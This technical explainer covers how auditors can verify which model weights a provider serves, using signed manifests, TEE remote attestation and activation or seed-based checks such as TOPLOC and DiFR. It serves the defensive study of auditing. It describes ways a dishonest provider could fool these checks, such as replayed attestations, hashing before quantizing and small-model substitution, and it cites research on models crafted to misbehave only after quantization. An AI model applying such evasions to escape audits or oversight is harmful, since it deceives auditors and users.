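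The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that anyone who quantizes or retrains a model should sign the result. But a new signature on 07ac doesn't show that it came from 91d4. That requires a separate signed record, which CoSAI calls a provenance claim, in which a named party attests that a model came from certain inputs by a certain process.

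*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for this record. The record contains the hashes of both sets of weights, the quantization method and a hash of the conversion program. It also gives the largest error and the mean squared error that quantization introduced in each layer. A verifier could reject a copy with unusually large errors in some layers, since these might indicate tampering.

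This error check can miss an attacker who chooses the original weights so that ordinary rounding brings out bad behaviour, because the errors will look normal. Sharif cites research in which attackers made models that looked harmless at full precision but misbehaved after quantization, with a success rate of 88.7%.

The record also depends on the signer's honesty. An auditor who has the original weights and the conversion program could repeat the conversion and compare hashes, provided the program produces identical files each time. Matching hashes would show where the copy came from, but not whether it behaves like the original. If the tests concern dangerous abilities, the evaluator should probably test the eight-bit copy as well. The record is still useful because the text-based tests in the 2024 and 2025 studies rarely detected eight-bit copies.

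Sharif's proposal has no official standing. Sharif, who works at the company CyberSecAI, submitted it on 31 March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is an individual Internet-Draft, and its "Standards Track" label is only the status Sharif hopes it will get. Such drafts are valid for at most six months, and this one expired on 2 October 2026. Sharif appears not to have renewed it.

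### NVIDIA's catalogue

NVIDIA began signing the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog, an online library of AI models and software, in March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025) describes the company as the first major model hub to do this. Users download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then run the OpenSSF tool on their own machines.

Each version of a model has its own signature. The example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* is a copy of Llama 3.1 70B with the version tag "bf16-tool-calling-fix". "bf16" is a sixteen-bit number format, and the rest of the tag suggests that NVIDIA fixed the model's use of outside tools but kept the name Llama 3.1 70B. A test report that gave only the model's name would not show whether the evaluator had tested the files from before or after the fix.

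Meta trained this model, but NVIDIA signed it. The signature shows that a user has the files NVIDIA published, but not that those files match the ones Meta released. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, whereas CoSAI recommends signing them as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release. CoSAI also considers a second signature at publication worthwhile, which would let a user check the model at both points.

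NVIDIA's 2025 announcement and its verification guide both claim that the company signs every model it publishes in the catalogue, but an NVIDIA security white paper describes complete coverage as an "eventual goal". The white paper may simply be older. Users can check whether a particular model is signed by looking for the "Signed" badge on its page.

Elsewhere, adoption seems patchy. ralphbean, a contributor to the signing project, noted in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* that Hugging Face had no feature yet for signing the models it received. Google called version 1.0 of the signing tool stable, but the package listing for version 1.1.1, from October 2025, still classes it as alpha software.

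These examples all concern downloadable models. Google recommends signing every model during training but doesn't say in its announcement whether it signs its own closed models, such as Gemini. Other frontier developers may sign their closed weights internally, but outsiders could not easily tell, and the signatures would not help an auditor unless the developer published them.

### What the server loaded

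A valid signature identifies files in storage but doesn't show that a remote server loaded them. CoSAI recommends verifying a model just before loading it, and Sigstore has a tool that does this on Kubernetes, which many companies use to run services. In ralphbean's proposal, the production system would check for signatures from the company's security and quality teams before serving a model.

These checks protect an honest provider against tampering and mistakes. But the provider runs them, so a customer must trust the provider to report the result truthfully. A dishonest provider could verify the genuine files and then load different ones. Someone who runs an NVIDIA model in their own data centre can look up which version the software selected and check its signature, but a customer who sends requests to someone else's data centre can't do this.

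Sharif's draft tries to close this gap by having the provider sign every reply, with a separate signing key for each deployment. The signature covers hashes of the prompt, the reply and the deployed weights, along with the time and a number that is never reused. If one of the gateways that Lin and colleagues audited replaced the developer's model with a cheaper one, it could not produce the developer's signature for the new reply.

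The developer could still cheat by running a quantized copy and signing the replies with the hash of the original weights, because its own software fills in the hash. Customers would then hold a signed false statement, which might be useful in a dispute, but they would need other evidence to show that it was false. The draft includes a field for a signed statement from the processor about what it loaded. The next section covers the attested hardware that would produce this statement.

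### Hashing closed weights

OMS also works for closed weights, but deciding who computes the hashes is harder. An evaluator of an open model can hash the same files it runs, while an evaluator of a closed model often reaches it through the developer's service and never sees the files.

The developer could compute the hashes and send them to the evaluator. If Anthropic had done this for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could have named the exact checkpoint in its results. Readers could then have seen that the version released in April had a different hash. METR would still have had to trust Anthropic's claim that the hash belonged to the model answering its questions.

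The evaluator would do better to run the tool on the developer's machines just before the test, then watch the test server load the same files. A machine that hashes one gigabyte per second can process Llama 4 Maverick's weights, which fill about 800 gigabytes at sixteen bits, in about 13 minutes. Access is harder than the computation, because the developer has to give an outsider access to its most valuable files, and the evaluator has to trust a machine that the developer controls.

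Someone other than the developer also has to keep a copy of the manifest, because otherwise the developer could replace it after the test. CoSAI's scheme allows signed claims about test scores, and ralphbean proposes tying such claims to a root hash, a single hash computed from the whole manifest. An evaluator could sign its report together with the root hash and give a copy to the regulator, which would need to store only the 64-character hash for each model. The developer could also record its own signature in a public log before the test begins, so anyone could see which files it had committed to.

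Someone must later hash the files in production and compare them with the signed list. An inspector who visited the data centre would learn only which files were in storage that day. A developer with advance notice could put the tested files there while its servers ran something else. Continuous checking would require the servers to hash the weights as they load them and sign the result with a key that the provider cannot use.

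## Attested hardware: the Attestable Audits prototype

Some processors already contain a key of this kind. The manufacturer builds this secret number into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign statements, called attestations, about the software it has loaded. The machine's owner can request a signature but should not be able to read the key or change what the chip signs.

The key usually supports a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Early TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program and had little memory. Newer ones, including AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) and have room for a language model. The hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can normally read their memory, but in a TEE the chip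 encrypts that memory and keeps the decryption key from the hypervisor.

### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know what a distant server is running. The details vary from chip to chip, but the exchange usually goes like this:

1. As the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next before running it. The firmware hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the core of the operating system, and so on up to the program that serves the model. Each hash goes into a register that software can add to but can't overwrite.
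2. The serving program generates a pair of keys inside the TEE and keeps the private one there.
3. The auditor sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the register's value, the nonce and a hash of the program's public key.
5. The auditor checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key to the manufacturer's root certificate, making sure that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of them.
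6. The auditor compares the register's value, known as the measurement, with the value that the approved software should produce.
7. The auditor uses the program's public key to encrypt its prompts, so that only the program in the TEE can read them.

The register follows a simple rule. When a component with hash h arrives, the chip replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and h together:

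R_new = H(R_old, h)

Changing any component, or the order in which they load, gives a different final value.

Without the nonce, a provider could save a report made while the right software was running and send it again after changing the software. If the report didn't include the program's key, the provider could use a machine running the right software to answer the challenge while sending the auditor's prompts to a different machine.

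An auditor can check an attestation directly or use an attestation service, as FAR.AI's *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* explains. If the software is open source, the auditor can also compute the expected measurement by building the program and hashing the result. This works only if the build produces identical files each time, and many builds don't.

### Getting the weights into the report

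The measurement covers the software, but the weights are usually loaded later, as data. In the earlier example, the evaluator tested a weights file with the hash 91d4, and the provider served an eight-bit copy with the hash 07ac. The same serving program may be able to load either file. Unless the weights are also hashed, the measurement is the same for both, and the auditor learns that approved code is running but not which model it runs.

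The serving program can fix this by hashing the weights as it loads them and adding the hash to the signed report. The auditor can rely on this hash because the measurement covers the program that computed it. Cai and colleagues built an attested endpoint for Llama 3 8B and describe how to add this check. The serving program has to be open source so that outsiders can confirm it hashes what it loads, but the weights can stay secret. Anyone can compute the right hash for an open model, while customers of a closed model can at least check that the same model name always comes with the same hash.

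In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) warns that a program may check the weights too early in the loading process. If it hashes the sixteen-bit file and then rounds the weights to eight bits while loading them onto the chip, the attestation report will contain 91d4 even though the server computes with different weights. An auditor could find the rounding step by reading the code, unless a setting outside the measurement switches it on. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's TEE-based AI service, and according to Gloria Z, its audit report treats such gaps in measurement as a major source of vulnerabilities. The measurement must include any feature flags, environment variables and launch options that affect the replies.

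Software can be completely measured and still be incorrect. During Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug, an attestation would have covered the faulty program like any other, but it could still have shown an auditor that servers with different chips were running different software.

Developers of closed models may not want to publish their serving code either. An auditor can then confirm only that the running program matches a measurement supplied by the developer. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes using two TEEs to give outsiders more assurance. The first compiles the secret source code and signs hashes of the code and the compiled program. The second runs agreed security checks on the same code and signs the results. If the hashes match, an outsider knows that the running program came from code that gave those results, without seeing the code. Imamura, who works at the confidential-computing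 company Acompany, has tested the second step by running a security scanner on a Python script, which is far simpler than a large AI company's serving software.

A hash of the weights has the same limitation, because it identifies a model without describing it. It becomes useful to a customer when someone has tested the model it identifies and signed the result.

### From an audited model to a served reply

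In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge link the test and the later service in this way. The design assumes the parties don't trust one another. The model provider supplies the weights but won't show them to anyone. The auditor supplies the test questions and the code that runs and scores them, and shows these only to the regulator, because a provider that saw the questions could train its model on them. A cloud company may own the machine, and neither the provider nor the auditor wants it to see what they supply.

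The audit runs in a newly started enclave (TEE), which generates a key pair and publishes an attestation of its software and public key. The provider and the auditor each verify the attestation, then send the enclave their encrypted material. The audit code runs against the model in a sandbox, which stops either party's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. Only one overall result leaves the enclave. The enclave then signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model and the audit material, publishes the statement in a transparency log, and shuts down.

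(The paper's text includes the result in the signed statement, but its pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately. Anyone who followed the pseudocode literally would leave a provider free to put a better score beside a genuine signature.)

Another enclave serves the model. It downloads the audit statement from the log and includes it in its own attestation. The provider uploads the weights, and the enclave hashes them and shuts down if they don't match the audited ones. A user then checks the attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The enclave returns the reply with a signed statement containing the hash of the weights, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. To confirm that the audited model produced the reply, the user verifies the signature and looks up the audit in the log. If the reply is harmful, the user can show a regulator that it came from a model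 that passed the audit.

Under this design, a valid statement with a reply is enough to answer the first three of the four questions. The signed replies in Sharif's draft establish much less, because the provider's own software fills in the hash.

The design also allows for quantization. An optional enclave running public code takes in the full weights, produces a quantized copy and signs the hashes of both, so the record doesn't depend on the provider's honesty. Schnabl and colleagues also let a provider audit the quantized copy and then serve the full model, on the grounds that the copy approximates it. This is risky when the audit tests for dangerous abilities, since the full model may be more capable than the copy.

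A signed score also doesn't show how many other audits the provider ran. Imamura points out that with TEE audits in general, a developer can run many and publish only the favourable ones. A regulator should therefore decide in advance which audit it requires.

### The price of the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built the prototype on Nitro Enclaves, which Amazon's cloud service offers on ordinary CPUs. They ran Llama 3.1 8B at four bits because memory was limited. Inside the enclave, the model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions from MMLU, news summaries from XSum, and user messages from ToxicChat, some of which try to provoke harmful replies. They repeated the tests without an enclave, and again on an NVIDIA L40S GPU with the sixteen-bit model.

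| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, sixteen bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only 10% but more than doubled the cost, mainly because it required renting a machine with twice as many cores, some of which the enclave couldn't use. Running the model on a CPU instead of a GPU raised the cost far more. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for a CPU without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 300-token reply takes nearly three minutes.

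These figures are a poor guide to current costs, because some GPUs now have TEEs of their own. NVIDIA's H100 was the first. It encrypts the data that passes between CPU and GPU, and it signs a separate report about its own firmware, which the auditor can check together with the CPU's. Cai and colleagues measured the overhead for Llama 3 8B on one H100:

| | With TEE | Without TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, one request at a time | 99 | 117 |
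| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 943 | 971 |
| Wait for the first token, one request | 71 ms | 65 ms |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests | 79 ms | 68 ms |

A provider that handles many requests at once would lose about 3% of its output. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for an 8B Llama model and almost none for a 70B one, presumably because a larger model does more computing for each byte that crosses the encrypted link.

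One H100 can't hold a frontier model, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues named the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit of the technology. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation removes this limit, at least within one system, by also encrypting the links between GPUs.

The prototype starts a fresh enclave for every session to keep one user's data from reaching the next. Copying the small model into the enclave takes up to two minutes, which the speeds above don't include. A provider with hundreds of gigabytes of weights could hardly do this for each customer. It would have to keep enclaves running and separate users in software, which auditors would then have to examine too.

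### Reusable audits with Cove

Attestable Audits works for one model, one auditor and one set of tests. If a second auditor joined, or the provider wanted to prove something else about the model, someone would have to design a new protocol and establish the chain of trust again.

*Cove*, a framework from 2026, breaks audits into standard attested steps that people can combine. Each step signs its inputs and outputs, so its output can serve as trusted input to the next. The framework covers confidential benchmarks and attested serving, as Attestable Audits does, and also lets two parties verify the abilities of each other's models. It runs on Intel TDX through dstack, a system for running programs in TEEs. *Dstack* (2025) describes a format that lets a program move between TEEs from different makers, which would reduce dependence on any one maker. So far, Cove's public code has demonstrated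 the confidential benchmark from start to finish.

Cove's main benefit for an auditor is probably having less to check. People could review each standard step once and reuse it, but each custom protocol needs a new review, and it is easy to miss a mistake like the unsigned score.

### Systems built for privacy or to protect weights

Companies mostly use TEEs to keep users' data private or to stop people from stealing model weights. The same hardware could prove which model is running, but neither use requires it to.

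Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a research design with both aims. A small program, the loader, runs in its own virtual machine and is the only software that handles unencrypted data on its way to the AI chip. It runs only programs that Anthropic's build system signed after several engineers reviewed the code. A security chip measures the loader's machine as it starts, and a separate keyserver releases the decryption keys only if the measurement is right. The rest of the inference server can change often because it never handles unencrypted prompts or weights.

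Outsiders learn nothing from this directly, because Anthropic's own keyserver does the checking. Anthropic is considering independent keyservers, run by other parties that would inspect the code themselves. Those parties would then know that approved code was handling the data. To learn which weights it was using, they would also need a hash of the weights, which the published design doesn't mention. Anthropic has separately committed to a prototype that ties outputs to specific weights, which would fill this gap. In June 2025 the company said it was too early in the work to predict any product.

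Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute are already in use. Gloria Z describes them, along with services from WhatsApp and a smaller company, Tinfoil, as following a common pattern. The user's device checks the server's attestation before it sends anything, then sets up an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. For this check to be meaningful, the company also has to let outsiders inspect the approved software or record its releases in a public log. Outsiders can then learn that approved code is running and that it doesn't hand prompts to the company. This privacy guarantee would still hold if the company swapped the weights, so it doesn't identify the model. Attestation would identify the model only if the company included the model's files in the measurement and published their hash.

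Tinfoil's design shows how a company could add this. Its measurement includes a configuration file. The first program to run enforces the file's requirements and adds the GPUs' attestations to the signed report. Such a file could also list the hash of the weights.

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, has the opposite aim. It lets a developer control where its model's weights can be decrypted when a customer, such as a bank or a government, runs the model in its own data centre. As OPAQUE's Imran Siddique put it, "WCM protects the model from the customer." Despite its name, WCM isn't a list of file hashes like the manifests in the previous section. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the customer's server requests a single-use challenge from a key broker and returns an attestation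 containing the challenge, the measurement of its software and an encryption key. If the attestation meets the conditions that the developer signed, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only this server can open. The developer can withdraw access later.

With WCM, the developer learns that an approved environment unlocked a particular set of weights. Anyone else would have to get this information from the developer or the broker, and the bank's customers would still not know whether the unlocked model wrote the answer they received. WCM is still a preview. OPAQUE reports that it has run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but its public suite of 91 tests uses made-up certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. Help Net Security concludes that passing the tests confirms the code's logic but not the security of anyone's hardware.

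The main commercial services don't offer even this much. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four large vendors, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that none of them makes NVIDIA's confidential computing available through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. Google rents out confidential virtual machines, but businesses that use Gemini through Google's cloud get no attestation with its replies.

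### Confidential tests by OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic

Evaluators have made more progress with TEEs than customers have. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined ran a pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that the aim was to see whether two organisations could agree on a test and run it without showing each other their secrets.

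GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's confidential questions. The enclave combined an H100 with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. Each side first provided a fake version of its material with the same structure as the real one, so that a researcher could write the test code without access to the real material. Both organisations then reviewed the code, checked the enclave's attestation and gave their approval. The enclave received the model and the questions through encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

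The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Transferring files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest writing, discussing and approving the code. The participants found the security information hard to interpret, and some asked for something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. Trask and colleagues list two further problems for real tests: the researcher could see the model's full architecture, and spreading a model over many GPUs might leak information through the timing of their messages.

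Two years later, evaluators used the same software, PySyft, with secret weights and prompts. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the tests on 27 August as the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts in GPU enclaves on Google's cloud. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or replies. The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) also lets each side redact parts of the code that the other reviews, which could help hide a model's architecture. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is working on similar methods with OpenMined, under an agreement that NIST announced in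 *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

If the enclave also hashed the weights and signed the hash together with the results, an evaluator such as METR would not have to trust the developer about which checkpoint it had tested. But Google's customers can't compare such a hash with anything, because the service they use isn't attested. For now, these projects keep tests secret, but customers still have to trust the company that the public service runs the tested model.

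### Trusting the chipmaker

Remote attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who can certify a key as belonging to a genuine chip can sign a report about any software without owning such a chip. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept, because outsiders can't see how the manufacturer creates and guards the keys.

The Attestable Audits prototype shows how much the choice of manufacturer matters. Amazon vouches for Nitro Enclaves, and Imamura notes that their isolation depends on the hypervisor. Amazon also sells access to Llama models, and three of its four endpoints failed the 2024 audit by Gao and colleagues. If Amazon attested its own Llama service with Nitro, customers would have only Amazon's word that it was serving the right model. The prototype makes more sense when another company serves the model on machines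 rented from Amazon. A similar question arises when Google serves its own models on TPUs it designs.

Collusion seems unlikely in ordinary commerce when the chipmaker and the provider are separate companies. NVIDIA and AMD would gain little by helping a small host pass off a quantized Llama as the original, and they would risk a large business. If parties trust different manufacturers, Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several kinds of TEE, so that each party can rely on the one it prefers. But each TEE would then hold the weights and test questions, and a flaw in any one could expose both.

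Open chip designs may help in the long run. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for the security parts of chips, and some commercial products already use them. But outsiders still can't easily confirm that a factory followed the published design.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs. Many attacks use only software. For example, another program on the same machine can infer secrets from the timing of operations, or alter the processor's voltage to cause errors that reveal them. Manufacturers can often fix these weaknesses with an update. Because the signed report includes the firmware version, an auditor can reject servers that haven't installed the update, though a server that passed an earlier check may already have been vulnerable.

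Physical attacks are harder to fix. Someone with access to the machine may be able to extract a key by attaching equipment to the connection between the processor and its memory, or by using predictable patterns in the encrypted data. A valid signature then proves very little. Help Net Security notes that WCM can't distinguish the chip's own signature from one an attacker made with a copied key. A provider that extracted one key could report the tested hash from any number of servers running something else, until the manufacturer noticed and revoked the key.

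The manufacturers reply that physical attacks are largely out of scope. They built these products mainly to keep out software attackers, including administrators with full control of the operating system, and they expect locked cages and cameras to keep people from tampering with the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a trend towards TEEs with very low overhead, even at the expense of physical resistance, so security also depends on the cloud company that guards the building. Anthropic likewise relies on its compute providers for physical security. OPAQUE points to the published attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

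This reply is reasonable when the aim is to protect a customer's data from a stray employee, but weaker when an auditor suspects the provider, which may own the building and employ the guards. A company that rents its servers from a large cloud has no such access, and the cloud has little reason to help it cheat. Extracting keys from chips would also be hard to explain as anything other than fraud, whereas a host that quietly quantizes a model to save money can call it a technical decision. TEEs therefore seem adequate against most commercial substitution. Gloria Z judges them much less favourably for a treaty between governments, which would have physical access, large intelligence services and possibly influence over the manufacturers. A later section describes a way to check a data centre without trusting its chips.

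### Servers without an attestation

Many AI chips still lack a complete TEE, which matters for a company such as Anthropic, which runs Claude on three kinds of chip. Its loader partly addresses this by keeping the sensitive steps on a processor that supports attestation and treating the AI chip as an attached device. The weights and prompts then travel to that chip without hardware encryption, and Anthropic calls on chip designers to add the missing features. Google and Apple both mention support for TEEs on their AI chips in their privacy designs, so the gap may narrow as companies replace older hardware.

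An attestation covers only one virtual machine, even if every server has a suitable chip. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor can start a second one with a different model, and that neither can detect the other. A provider could keep its attested servers for customers who check and send everyone else to a cheaper model, so the fourth question remains unanswered for every reply without a signed statement. Automatic checking would make this much harder. If the provider's app connected only to servers with a valid attestation, as the private AI services' apps are meant to do, customers would not have to check for themselves. But the provider usually writes the app, so outsiders would have to inspect the app too.

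## Activation fingerprints and shared seeds: TOPLOC and DiFR

An auditor who has a copy of the weights can check a reply without trusting the chip that produced it. The provider keeps a small record of its computation, such as a few activations or the random seed it used to pick tokens. The auditor, or someone the auditor trusts, then runs the same model over the same text and compares the results, allowing for rounding differences. If the copy of the weights used for this check has the committed hash, matching results are evidence that the tested weights could have produced the reply.

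These schemes require the provider's cooperation. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that this distinguishes them from audits a customer can run alone. In return, the verifier gets far more information from each reply than the text alone would provide, so a few tokens can be enough to detect a copy of the model quantized to four bits.

### Checking a finished reply

The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's finished reply into the model. At each position, the model computes activations and logits from the tokens the provider sent, so a different choice early in the reply doesn't spoil the comparison later. If the verifier generated its own reply, that reply would soon diverge from the provider's. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different replies to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even without deliberate randomness.

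Checking a reply this way also takes less chip time than generating it. A model must finish each token before starting the next, so the chip has to read the weights from memory again at every step. The verifier already has all the tokens and can process them in one parallel pass, called prefill. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times as many tokens per second. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes checks up to 100 times faster than generation, but seems to compare their start-to-finish times. A busy provider generates replies for many customers at once, which uses its chips more efficiently, so the smaller figure is the better guide to what an auditor would pay.

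### TOPLOC's 258 bytes

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed a record small enough to keep for every reply. They work at Prime Intellect, a company that trains models partly on computers contributed by other people. The method has four steps:

1. While the model writes, the provider collects the activations of its last layer for each stretch of 32 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of these per token, or 131,072 per stretch.
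2. The provider picks the 128 largest and notes the position and value of each.
3. It finds a polynomial that passes through these 128 points and stores the polynomial's coefficients.
4. The verifier recomputes the activations, finds its own 128 largest, and uses the polynomial to look up the provider's values at those positions.

As a simplified example, suppose the two largest activations are 10 at position 3 and 14 at position 5. The line y = 2x + 4 passes through both points, so the provider stores only the numbers 2 and 4. A verifier whose largest activations are also at positions 3 and 5 gets 10 and 14 from the formula and compares them with its own values. If a different model produced the record, that model's largest activations will mostly be at other positions, and the full polynomial will return unrelated numbers at the verifier's positions.

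The polynomial for 128 points has 128 coefficients. TOPLOC uses arithmetic that wraps around at a number just below 65,536, so each coefficient fits in two bytes. There are more positions than this arithmetic can distinguish, so the software replaces each position with its remainder after division by a number chosen to give all 128 positions different remainders. The divisor takes another two bytes. The total is 258 bytes for 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 bytes for all the activations.

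The verifier must then decide how much disagreement to accept. Most models use a sixteen-bit number format with an exponent, which sets a number's rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. TOPLOC accepts a record if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, the mantissas, which range from 0 to 127, must also differ by a mean of at most 10 and a median of at most 8.

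Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Prime Intellect's own INTELLECT-1. They generated and checked replies on different GPUs and with different software for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, though this doesn't establish a zero error rate for other models and hardware. The margin for eight-bit (FP8) computation was small, and a lightly retrained model might pass.

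Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's thresholds, which are the same for every model, fail to detect minor changes such as quantization. But when they trained a separate classifier for each model on TOPLOC's error measurements, the classifiers detected four-bit copies from a few tokens. So it seems that the records contain enough information and that the fixed thresholds are the weak point.

### Use at Prime Intellect

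In 2025 Prime Intellect used TOPLOC to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Outside contributors ran the current checkpoint on their own machines, generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and sent them back with TOPLOC records. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, trusted validators with the same weights recomputed the activations for a random part of each submission, typically within a minute. The company trained the model on answers that passed. If a submission failed, the system rejected it, penalised the contributor and removed the machine from the pool. Making the records reduced the contributors' output by about 1%.

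On 23 June 2025, Prime Intellect announced a larger project, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), with a second version of TOPLOC. More than 1,250 GPUs joined within three days. The model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, was too large for one machine, so each machine ran one part of it and passed its activations to the next. The company released four million of the resulting reasoning traces in July.

These projects show that the records are practical to make and check at scale. But Prime Intellect was checking its own contributors' work, so it already had the weights and every prompt. An outside auditor of a commercial service usually has neither.

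### Who wrote the reply?

A matching TOPLOC record shows that the right model processed the reply, but another model may have written it. A provider could have a small model write the answer, then run the large model once over the finished text and record the activations from that pass. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would be pointless because the provider would still pay to run the correct model. But it would pay only for a single parallel pass. If that pass costs between a fifth and a third as much as generating the reply with the large model, and the small model adds a tenth, the provider still saves more than half.

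Prime Intellect added a check for replies written by a smaller model. The validators look at the probabilities that the large model gives to the tokens in the reply. If a smaller model wrote the text, the large model will give some tokens very low probabilities, which form a second cluster near zero. Contributors could also save work by stopping early, so a reply that ends before the maximum length must end with a stop token that the large model gave a probability above 0.1.

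A provider might also invent activations that fit the committed weights without running the genuine model on the text. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) treats resistance to this as a stronger requirement than detecting real activations from a wrong model, because a provider knows the weights and can work backwards from them.

Looking for improbable tokens catches only crude substitutions, because models are supposed to choose unlikely tokens sometimes. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider can therefore claim to have drawn any token that has a nonzero probability. To rule this out, the verifier must be able to repeat the random choice.

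### Gumbel sampling with a shared seed

Computers usually make random choices with numbers calculated from a starting value, the seed. Anyone with the seed and the same software can calculate the same numbers. Most serving software uses them to pick tokens by the Gumbel-max method. For every token i in the vocabulary, it draws a number g_i from a bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and adds it to the token's logit ℓ_i:

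z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

T is the temperature, which controls how much the noise affects the choice. The software picks the token with the largest z. Because the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly the probability the model assigns it at temperature T.

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR* (short for "divergence from reference"), repeats this calculation with the verifier's own logits and the provider's seed. The score for each position is the distance by which the provider's token falls short of the verifier's choice:

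score = z(verifier's choice) − z(provider's token)

Take a model with only four tokens, the prompt "The sky is" and a temperature of 1. The verifier computes the logits, and the seed supplies the noise:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| clear | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| grey | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| falling | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The model assigns the highest probability to "blue", but "clear" ranks first once this noise is added. If the provider also returned "clear", the score is 0. If it returned "falling", the score is 2.1 − (−0.8) = 2.9, which rounding could hardly explain.

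Now suppose the provider runs a quantized copy, which gives "clear" a logit of 1.35 and "grey" a logit of 1.1. With the same noise, their sums are 1.95 and 2.0, so the copy picks "grey". The verifier scores "grey" at 2.1 − 1.9 = 0.2. An honest provider would occasionally get a score like this from rounding, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens. It also caps very large scores so that a few of them can't dominate the average.

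The method needs many tokens because most of them match even when the model or seed is wrong. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B honestly on various setups, its tokens matched the verifier's choices about 99% of the time. A four-bit copy matched 92% of the time. Even with the wrong seed, 76% of tokens matched, because one token often has such a high probability that the noise doesn't change the choice.

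A simpler test ignores the seed and measures cross-entropy, which is how unlikely the reply's tokens are, on average, under the verifier's model. It needs roughly five to ten times as much text to detect changes such as quantization, and a provider can defeat it. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a four-bit copy until its replies' cross-entropy matched the genuine model's, after which the test did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still detected the copy, because the lower temperature didn't make it pick the tokens the seed required.

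### How many tokens it takes

Karvonen and colleagues tested two models with 8 billion weights and one with 30 billion, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 2,000 prompts. They made four changes, one at a time: reducing the weights to four bits, using the wrong seed, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and storing the KV cache at eight bits. The KV cache holds results from earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them, and compressing it saves memory.

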